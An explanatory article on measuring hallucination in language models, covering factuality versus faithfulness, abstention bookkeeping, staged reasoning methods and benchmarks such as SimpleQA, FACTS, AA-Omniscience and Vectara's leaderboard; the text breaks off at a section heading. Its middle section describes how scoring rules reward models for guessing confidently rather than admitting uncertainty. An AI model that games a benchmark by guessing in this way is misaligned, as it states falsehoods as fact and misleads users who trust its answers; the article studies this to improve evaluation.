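# Measuring hallucination across tasks, and whether structured reasoning reduces it

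## Hallucination, abstention and stages of reasoning

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the source material the model was told to use. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting one word or word fragment after another, which does not guarantee that a fluent sentence is true. One popular group of proposed remedies makes the model work in stages before it gives a final answer, for example by writing out its reasoning, drawing up a plan, or checking and revising a draft. Whether such structured reasoning lowers the rate of hallucination has to be tested by experiment, and the result depends a good deal on what the experimenter counts.

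### Factuality and faithfulness

To call a statement false, a judge (the person or model that labels the answers) needs a reference to compare it with. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that a fictional character has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to name its reference before counting hallucinations, and to state what the model could see and which source takes precedence when two conflict. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, likewise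 defines hallucination as content that lacks support under the task's stated frame of reference.

The reference may be the world at large, a document supplied with the request, or the conversation so far. Agreement with the world is factuality; support by a supplied document is faithfulness. The two can come apart inside a single phrase. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election. One model's summary nevertheless referred to the "2016 London mayoral election". The year is right, so the detail is factual, but nobody could have found it in the article, so it is unfaithful. (The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a Conservative MP who does not exist. That is a fabrication,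 and it fails on both counts.)

Not everyone would count the added year as a fault. The journalist's own summary also included it, and Maynez and colleagues argued for tolerating such additions when they are correct and improve the summary. A hospital that wants a summary of one patient's file might not accept them, even when they are correct.

An answer can also be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model would make this error if it answered "Paris" when asked where the games were held according to the document.

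In a conversation, a model's output also has to be checked against the conversation itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, counts conflicts with the user's instructions and with the model's own earlier text among faithfulness errors. If a model proposes a meeting on Tuesday and later calls it the Thursday meeting, the judge has to reread the chat to find the error, because outside sources can't reveal it.

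Bang and colleagues define hallucination differently, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and they treat plain factual error as a separate problem. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked a year later for the most recent Summer Olympics, the answer "Tokyo" is out of date but matches what the model learned. Their definition doesn't count this as a hallucination, but the broader one does, because the model presented something false as fact. Their definition distinguishes an outdated model from one that makes things up, which is useful to anyone trying to fix it. But it is hard to apply in practice, because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia.

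### Correct, wrong or no answer

It is easiest to see what a fall in hallucination can mean on short factual questions. Many tests use closed-book questions, which the model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents. SimpleQA, a set of such questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has a judge mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

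The last mark covers abstention, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines as refusing to answer a query. A model may abstain because the question has no answer, because its confidence is low, or because a reply could do harm. The simplest form is "I don't know". Sometimes a model disclaims any knowledge and then offers a guess, so the judge needs a rule for marking such replies. Under the instructions for *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised question set, a hedged reply that commits to one answer is marked correct or incorrect based on that answer, while a reply that offers several candidates without choosing is marked not attempted. Small differences in wording can change the mark. In one example from the original SimpleQA instructions, "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" is not attempted.

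With three outcomes, a model has two ways to reduce its wrong answers. It can turn them into correct ones, or it can stop giving them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, turn this into exact bookkeeping by following each question from before a change to after it. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. After some change in procedure it corrects 8 of its old errors, spoils 3 answers that used to be right, and declines 20 questions, of which it had previously got 15 wrong and 5 right. The wrong answers that remain are the old ones, less the net corrections, less the wrong answers withheld:

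40 − (8 − 3) − 15 = 20

Wrong answers have halved, and three quarters of that drop comes from abstaining. The number of correct answers is still 60, because 8 newly correct answers offset the 3 that became wrong and the 5 that became abstentions.

A doctor or lawyer may well prefer no answer to a confident error, and a model that withholds 15 wrong answers along with 5 right ones is choosing fairly well. But the number of wrong answers would fall even if the model chose which answers to withhold at random. Randomly withholding 25 of the original 100 answers would remove, on average, 10 wrong answers and 15 correct ones, without improving the model.

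This is why a count of errors means little without coverage, the share of questions a model attempts. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Out of all the questions, the first model gets 0.05% wrong and 4.95% right, while the second gets 8% wrong and 72% right. These figures aren't enough to tell which model is better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, since the second might be just as accurate if it kept only its answers to the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

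Skill at answering and skill at declining do not always rise together. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests built around questions that a model should decline, found that the two rose together on maths problems with missing information but diverged on questions that required information newer than the models' training data.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall. They count a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears. They count it as known only if the model can also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk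 club.

Reasoning while answering a question does not change the model's stored knowledge. It may help the model recall a stored fact or work out a missing one from others, but it cannot supply a fact that the model neither stores nor can infer. Search can supply such a fact from an outside source. Bang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both point out that abstention prevents a false statement but adds no knowledge.

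### Ways of making a model reason in stages

The oldest technique, and the one that uses the least compute, is step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the user either shows the model a few worked examples or adds the phrase "Let's think step by step", and the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. This only adds text, so it still takes one model call (one request and one reply).

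Reasoning models produce such text, called a reasoning trace, without the prompt because developers have trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well) or on reasoning written by another model. Some have a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off. The trace is also generated within one call, though it is often far longer than the text a prompt would elicit.

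Plan-then-solve prompts separate planning from execution. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) gives an example in which the first prompt instructs the model to write a numbered list of subtasks without carrying any out, and a second prompt instructs it to execute a subtask and report the result. This adds text and a model call for the plan, plus a call for each subtask if each has its own prompt.

The best-known draft-check-revise procedure is Chain-of-Verification, described in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023). The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In the paper's example, a request for politicians born in New York produces a list headed by Hillary Clinton. The model answers the check question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"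 with Chicago, and its revised list starts with Donald Trump instead.

A model tends to repeat its own mistake when that mistake is in its context, so stricter versions of the design leave the draft out of the calls that answer the check questions. The strictest version answers each question in a separate call, which increases the number of calls, although they can run at the same time.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and compare the results. Self-consistency, as Yu and colleagues describe it, samples several lines of reasoning and combines their answers, for instance by keeping the most common one. This requires extra calls. Agreement among the samples can also measure confidence, so if five attempts yield five different dates, the system can decline to answer. Designers can therefore use the same samples to increase the number of correct answers or to abstain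 more often, which lowers coverage.

Finally, some procedures include a stage that uses a search engine or a collection of documents, and only these procedures bring in new evidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that search could answer their check questions, but they left it out so that the model would work without outside sources. If they had included it, a fall in errors could have come from the checking, the search results, or both.

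### One question, three procedures

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" They could switch the Google model's thinking mode on and off. With thinking off, the model hallucinated, naming Jitari Malla. The tenth king was Birendra, who reigned from 1972 to 2001.

With thinking on, the same model listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. It had not looked anything up or been retrained in between, so it must already have stored the fact. In the terms of Calderon and colleagues, its earlier failure was a "lost key", a failure to recall a fact it had stored.

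Gekhman and colleagues did not try a check-and-revise procedure on this question, but one could work in five calls. The first call drafts "Jitari Malla". The second proposes checks, perhaps "Which dynasty ruled the Kingdom of Nepal?" and "Who was the first king of Nepal?" Two further calls, which do not include the draft, answer these questions. If the answer to the first is the Shah dynasty, a king named Malla looks out of place. The fifth call takes the draft, the checks and their answers, and writes the final reply.

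In that reply, the model might count forward from the first king and reach Birendra, which would correct the answer. It might conclude only that the draft cannot be right and say that it does not know, which would remove the error but teach the user nothing about Nepal. Or it might replace one wrong king with another, in which case the five calls would not have improved the answer. A test that counts only wrong answers would give the first two outcomes the same score.

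Even when thinking improves an answer, the content of the reasoning steps may not be the cause. Gekhman and colleagues describe another question, about the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on. Yet the trace contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to run a search that was not available. When the researchers replaced the trace with "Let me think." repeated to about the same length, the model still answered 2018, but with a very short filler it got the year wrong.

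Filler was not enough for the Nepal question. With thinking off, the model answered correctly when researchers gave it the facts from its earlier trace with the answer removed, but it named the seventh king when they gave it meaningless text of similar length. This question seems to have needed the content of the reasoning, while the other seems to have needed only room to compute. These are single cases chosen as illustrations, but they show that the label "reasoning" can cover different things. A staged procedure may also bring longer text, more calls, search results or a greater readiness to abstain, and a reasoning model is trained differently as well. Any of these, rather than the structure itself, could explain a fall in hallucinations.

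## Measuring hallucination in short factual questions

A typical closed-book question has one checkable answer, as in "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). A judge, usually another language model, compares each reply with a reference answer and labels it correct, wrong or an abstention. Most of the confusion arises because different tests divide the number of wrong answers by different totals and call each result a hallucination rate.

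### Four rates from the same counts

Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions. Four rates follow:

- Accuracy = C / (C + W + A)
- Hallucination ratio = W / (C + W + A)
- Error rate among attempts = W / (C + W)
- Guessing rate = W / (W + A)

The hallucination ratio is the share of all test questions that get a false answer. The error rate among attempts is the share of the model's answers that are false, which is what matters to someone who has received an answer. Among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, the guessing rate is the share it answered wrongly rather than declining to answer.

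Suppose a developer changes a model and runs it on the same 100 questions before and after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Hallucination ratio | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate among attempts | 43% (30 of 70) | 33% (30 of 90) |
| Guessing rate | 50% (30 of 60) | 75% (30 of 40) |

The developer could truthfully report that hallucination had stayed the same, fallen by more than a fifth or risen by half.

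We can't tell from the totals which report is fairest. The model may now answer 20 questions it used to decline, get them all right and repeat its 30 old errors. In that case nobody is worse off, and the guessing rate rises only because its denominator has lost 20 abstentions. But the totals would be the same if the model corrected 20 of its old errors and gave false answers to 20 questions it used to decline. We can distinguish these cases only with a record of each question before and after, like the one Zhang and colleagues kept.

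The guessing rate behaves oddly at the extremes too. A model that never abstains has a guessing rate of 100% even if it makes one mistake in a thousand questions, while a model that knows nothing and admits it scores a perfect 0%. Accuracy has to accompany the guessing rate, and the two together give back the hallucination ratio:

Hallucination ratio = guessing rate × (1 − accuracy)

In the example, 75% × 40% = 30%.

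### SimpleQA and its successors

OpenAI built SimpleQA in 2024 to be hard for its own models. The people who wrote the questions saw answers from four OpenAI models, for most of the project all versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one of the four got it wrong. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two answers matched. That left 4,326 questions. After a third person answered 1,000 of them, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, mostly because they were ambiguous or reputable sources disagreed. (The judge did well in a small check: the researchers read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.)

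SimpleQA excluded questions that all four models answered correctly, so its scores do not estimate how often a model is wrong in everyday use. They are better suited to comparing models, though the ranking depends on which rate is used. The figures below are calculated from the shares of correct, wrong and unattempted questions in the 2024 paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination ratio | Error rate among attempts | Guessing rate |
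|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 61% | 61% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 36% | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 63% | 89% | 69% |

GPT-4o gave more correct answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also many more wrong ones, because it almost never declined to answer. The bottom two rows are more relevant to reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had about the same accuracy as GPT-4o mini but gave 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, almost entirely because it declined more often. When either model did answer, it was wrong about nine times in ten.

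Researchers at Google later found that SimpleQA contained redundant questions, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. For *SimpleQA Verified*, they removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, dropped questions whose sources conflicted and discarded easy questions that three leading models all answered correctly, which left 1,000 questions. These changes affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's score even though the model stayed the same. The score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 when they gave numerical answers an acceptable range, so that 8,333 UN volunteers could count as correct where the reference answer was 8,282. It fell to 55.6 when they removed the easy questions.

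On the new set, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 99% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 36%. Their error rates among attempted questions were almost equal, at 44% and 46%, but Gemini gave wrong answers to 44% of all questions and Claude to 16%. Claude also answered fewer questions correctly, 19% against Gemini's 55%. These results don't show which model was better at judging when to decline a question, because that requires comparing them at equal attempt rates. With search tools switched on, models scored almost perfectly, so the test measures little besides recall of stored facts.

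Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, took their closed-book questions from topics that many users had shown interest in, and some read like search queries ("who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song"). Every answer had to appear in Wikipedia, so it was probably in the models' training data. To make the set difficult, the researchers ran five open-weight models and kept only the questions that none of them answered correctly. They chose open-weight models so that the filter would not single out any of the commercial models in the ranking, a weakness of SimpleQA, whose questions were selected against GPT-4. Three people then checked each question, and the final set has 2,104 questions.

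In this test, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and its GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly, a gap smaller than the margin of error. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so o3 gave wrong answers to about 41% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 31%. A ranking by accuracy puts o3 slightly ahead and doesn't show that difference. A ranking by hallucination ratio can be just as misleading. The small GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers to about 16% of the questions, compared with about 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model in the test. GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong answers because it declined two thirds of the questions, and it answered only 16% correctly, compared with 76% for Gemini 3 Pro.

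### AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the guessing rate under the name "hallucination rate". The figure comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent running on GPT-5 drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, made vague ones more specific and removed those that were too easy or could not be fixed. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 may favour models from the same family.

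The test invites abstention. Its instructions tell the model to be clear when it does not know and add that this is better than a wrong answer. The judge also has a fourth label, for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. If the reference value for the heat content of coal coke is 24.8, then "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. Partial answers join the abstentions in the denominator of the published rate:

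"Hallucination rate" = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstentions)

Other tests use the term "hallucination rate" for other formulas. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which draws its questions from a knowledge graph, has two such rates. One leaves abstentions out of the denominator, so it is a form of the error rate among attempts.

The main score in AA-Omniscience is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When it launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues point out, though no model came close to doing that.

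They also classed the small Claude 4.5 Haiku among the more reliable models because its guessing rate was only 26%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. However, Haiku's accuracy was only 16%, compared with 39% for Grok 4. By the formulas above, leaving partial answers aside, Haiku was wrong in about 58% of the answers it gave and Grok 4 in about 50%, so an answer from Grok 4 was more likely to be correct even though Haiku declined to answer more often.

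Scores have risen considerably since then. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51% at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Greater caution alone can't explain both changes. The hallucination ratio is the guessing rate times the share of questions not answered correctly, and both of these fell, so the number of wrong answers must have fallen by more than 44%.

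In October the firm replaced the question set. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on it, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its guessing rate is about 57%, which means that even the leading model gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains.

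On the new version, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest guessing rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on the old version was 1%, from another very small model. Declining is easier for a model that can answer few questions correctly, because it should decline nearly every question.

A company's own test can give a very different number. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the company first listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI also changed the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%, and kept revising the metric afterwards. Both testers found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But their rates for GPT-6 Astra were 2% and 51%, and neither figure means much without the questions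 and formula used to produce it.

### Questions that a model should not answer

SimpleQA, FACTS and AA-Omniscience all ask questions that have a known answer, so a correct answer is always better than abstaining. People also ask questions that nobody can answer or that leave out something essential. *AbstentionBench* covers both in its 20 datasets, along with questions that rest on a false premise, depend on subjective interpretation, or need more recent information than the model has.

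On unanswerable questions, a test mainly measures whether the model abstains. Every definite answer is an error, so the hallucination ratio equals the guessing rate, and the error rate among attempts is always 100%. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect result, so the test also needs answerable questions.

*AbstentionBench* tested 20 leading models and found that larger ones were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training a model to reason made its abstention worse, by 24% on average. Abstention declined even in maths and science, where reasoning models get the most explicit training. This is some of the clearest evidence against the idea that more reasoning automatically means fewer false statements, but it concerns the effect of training and does not show what happens when one trained model thinks for longer.

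A later study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to refuse explicitly. If so, much of the weakness lies in failing to act on this internal signal, which training might fix more easily than a lack of knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses a wider range of questions. They cover made-up subjects, events after a model's training data ends, and obscure facts, and some deliberately omit necessary context. The study also checks whether the model's stated confidence fits the answers it does give.

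### Why scoring can reward a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models answer even when unsure because of how most tests award points. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. On an ordinary test, guessing would have been the right strategy, because a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

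On any test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that always admits uncertainty, because some guesses will be right and wrong ones lose no points. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will therefore tend to choose versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might still rank below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

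A penalty changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability p can expect to earn

p − k(1 − p)

by answering. This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, when

p > k / (1 + k)

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
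| 9 | 90% |

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester deducts t / (1 − t) points for each error. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a 67% threshold. The AA-Omniscience net score uses a penalty of 1 (k = 1), so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

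Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On the FACTS questions, o3 scores 1.3 points higher than GPT-5 when there is no penalty, but it makes about 10 more errors per 100 questions. GPT-5 moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about 0.13 points per wrong answer.

Both SimpleQA papers and the FACTS leaderboard also report an F-score, which combines accuracy with accuracy among attempts but can still reward guessing. It equals 2C / (2C + 2W + A), where C, W and A are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Answering a question with probability p of being right, instead of abstaining, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess that has a better than 20% chance of being right. OpenAI's researchers credited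 Kalai with pointing out a milder form of this problem, that a guess with a 50% chance always raises the score, and suggested fixing it with a set penalty for wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination tests would solve the problem, because developers would still be trying to score well on all the other benchmarks. They want the established benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the required confidence in the instructions. A model could then answer more questions when the required confidence is low and abstain more often when it is high. Without a stated confidence level, a cautious model and a bold one can each score best under a different penalty, and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

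Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low guessing rate. With these weights, a model's index can fall slightly when it replaces an abstention with a correct answer. A model with Claude Fable 5.2's results, for example, would have about 2,370 correct answers, 360 wrong ones and 270 partial answers or abstentions. Turning one abstention into a correct answer would raise its accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. It would also raise its guessing rate by 0.09 points, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, and there would be one fewer of those. A plain penalty for each wrong answer doesn't have this flaw.

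### Objections to the scoring account

The mathematics shows what would maximise a score, which is not enough to conclude that scoring made today's models guess. Models evaluated on the same benchmarks behave very differently. On FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer 1.4% of the questions, while GPT-5 mini declined 67.6%. Benchmarks may well push every developer towards guessing, but such a large difference means that developers' own choices, or the limits of each model's knowledge, also matter a great deal.

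*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations for hallucination besides scoring. One is a mathematical result that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which would make some hallucination unavoidable. The other is training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Neither contradicts Kalai and colleagues, who argue that a model would pick up errors from its initial training even if the training text contained none. They add that a model can always avoid a false answer by saying "I don't know", and they argue that models seldom do so because of how they are scored.

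A stated confidence threshold works only if the model can judge its own chance of being correct. In the SimpleQA study, models asked to attach a percentage to each answer consistently overstated their confidence. Such a model, told to answer only when it is 75% sure, would answer many questions on which its real chance was much lower. But when o1-preview was asked the same question 100 times, the frequency of its most common answer roughly matched that answer's chance of being correct. So for at least one reasoning model, repeated answers gave usable information about its reliability, even if asking for a percentage was a poor way to get it.

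Training may help a model use such information. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to adjust how often they refuse according to their confidence, and found that models with only 4 billion parameters could judge their own answers about as well as leading models. It also found that, among several leading models, the more accurate ones were not consistently better at judging their confidence, which supports treating accuracy and self-judgment as separate skills.

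A fixed penalty, however, builds a single attitude to risk into the model. Someone looking for quiz answers may welcome a guess that a pharmacist would not. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) raises this objection against earlier training methods. It also notes that a previous attempt to train models on confidence targets written into the prompt failed because the models did not learn to behave differently at different targets, and it offers a new method meant to solve this problem. The proposal of Kalai and colleagues therefore requires a skill that models may need special training to acquire.

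Kalai and colleagues concede that three labels are crude. A date that is off by a day gets the same label as one that is off by a century, and no label is a good fit for an answer that hedges or leaves out a doubtful detail. The labels fit a biography with one false sentence among fifty even less well.

The argument in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" applies equally to reasoning models. The paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Reasoning helped because the question contained the information needed to answer it. Reasoning cannot supply a stranger's birthday that the model never stored, and under ordinary scoring a guess still has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

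## Measuring hallucination in summaries, long answers and conversations

A short factual question has one answer to mark, but a summary, biography or chat contains many statements, some true and some false. Before calculating a hallucination rate, the tester has to choose whether to mark whole responses, sentences or individual claims. The same text can score well by one of these units and badly by another.

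### Summaries checked against a document

The best-known test of summaries is the Hallucination Leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents. Models receive articles one at a time and are told to summarise each using only the information in it. HHEM, a detection model that Vectara also sells, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of a model's summaries that HHEM flagged. This rate excludes refusals, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

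The first version of Vectara's leaderboard opened in 2023 and used about 1,000 articles. The texts came from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia, and half were shorter than about 217 words (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). The leading models eventually had similar scores, and in late 2025 Vectara launched a second version with harder material. It has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments), from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex. One sample, from a chip's reference manual, explains which input pins set the boot order.

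Vectara also reworded the prompt, which now forbids inference and limits a summary to a fifth of the article's length. The judge is now the commercial edition of HHEM instead of the open one. (It had changed before: Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announcement introduced a new judge and a new leaderboard together.)

When Vectara ran existing models on the new articles, their rates were much higher than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Scores are therefore comparable only within one version of the test. A chart that took older models' scores from the first version and newer models' scores from the second would show hallucination rising as models improved, even if only the test had changed.

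Counting whole summaries also gives a summary with one wrong date the same weight as one with six invented quotations, and longer summaries have more chances to contain an error. If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, about 6% of three-sentence summaries and 18% of ten-sentence summaries will contain a hallucination. Vectara found higher rates on longer articles, but some of the increase may come from longer summaries rather than from difficulty in reading long texts.

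Even when people label individual sentences, researchers have to combine the labels into a verdict on the whole summary. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses two older sets of news summaries that reach this verdict differently. In QAGS-C, three experts vote on each sentence, and a summary passes only if every sentence wins a majority. In SummEval, three experts rate the whole summary from 1 to 5, and it counts as a hallucination unless all three give it a 5.

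The tester must also decide whether a true addition counts as a hallucination. FaithBench, which Tamber and colleagues used to test judges, contains 750 summaries written by ten models. Human annotators separated unwanted hallucinations from "benign" ones, which general knowledge supports but the source article does not, like the correct election year in the Goldsmith summary. By Tamber and colleagues' count, 53% of the summaries had an unwanted hallucination. Adding the benign and questionable cases raises the figure to 73%. Neither is a typical rate, because FaithBench uses articles on which detection models often disagreed.

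A model with a low hallucination rate does not necessarily write good summaries, either. Tamber and colleagues point out that a model that only copied sentences from the article would avoid hallucination altogether.

### Long answers, claim by claim

For biographies and other long answers, the usual unit is the single claim. A model first splits the answer into short statements that can each be true or false. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three of them. A judge then looks for evidence for each claim, and the score is

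Precision = supported claims / all claims

FActScore made this method popular in 2023 by checking biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE followed in 2024, using web search to check answers to a wider range of prompts, called LongFact.

Suppose a model gives a short answer before some change in procedure and a long one after it.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 40 |
| False claims | 1 | 6 |
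| True claims | 9 | 34 |
| Precision | 90% | 85% |
| Contains a hallucination? | Yes | Yes |

A tester who counts the answers that contain any false claim will see no change, because both answers do. The share of claims that are false has risen from 10% to 15%, and their number from one to six. But the long answer also contains 25 more true claims, which a reader may have wanted.

To give credit for these, SAFE's makers added a measure of recall, which *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out as follows. Let S be the number of supported claims and K the number that a full answer should contain:

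Recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The ranking of the two answers depends on K. If K is 9, both have full recall, and the short one scores higher, at 95% to 92%. If K is 20, the short answer's recall is only 45% and it scores 60%, while the long one still scores 92%.

In the original method, K was the median number of claims that a group of models produced. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object that the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question, and that the number of claims other models produce is a poor guide to it. They instead retrieve documents about the question, extract reference facts from them, and have a model rate each fact for relevance and importance. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, and testers can choose to give the important ones more weight.

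Jafari and colleagues' results show that making more claims can improve recall very little. On LongFact prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38. Gemini's unweighted recall was 44% and GPT-4o mini's was 43%, but Gemini's precision was lower, at 29% compared with 39%. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are generally better at precision than recall, though on LongFact three of the six models they tested had higher recall than precision.

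These precision figures are low, and for biographies none of the six models exceeded 14%. Most of the failed claims failed because the judge found no support for them, while a smaller share contradicted the evidence. A true claim also fails if the retrieved pages don't mention it, so Yu and colleagues keep a third category, "unknown". Missing support is itself an error when a model has to rely on a supplied document, but in an open search it may only mean that the search was poor. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a hallucination rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on LongFact. Those models are much stronger, but differences in the evidence and the rules for using it probably account for some of the gap.

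Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, avoided the problem of evidence by asking roughly 30 models for his biography and marking the replies himself. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) counts false facts per answer without adjusting for length. Thirteen replies had none. The longest reply, from gpt-oss-20b, had at least ten, and it was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which had none. One Qwen model replied that no widely recognised figure had that name, so it gave no false biography but also no information. The test covers one person and one prompt, so it works better as an illustration than as a ranking.

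Splitting answers into claims seems reliable, but deciding whether a claim is true is harder. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one matched the original text, and the model had missed only three claims.

### Conversations with sources: HalluHard

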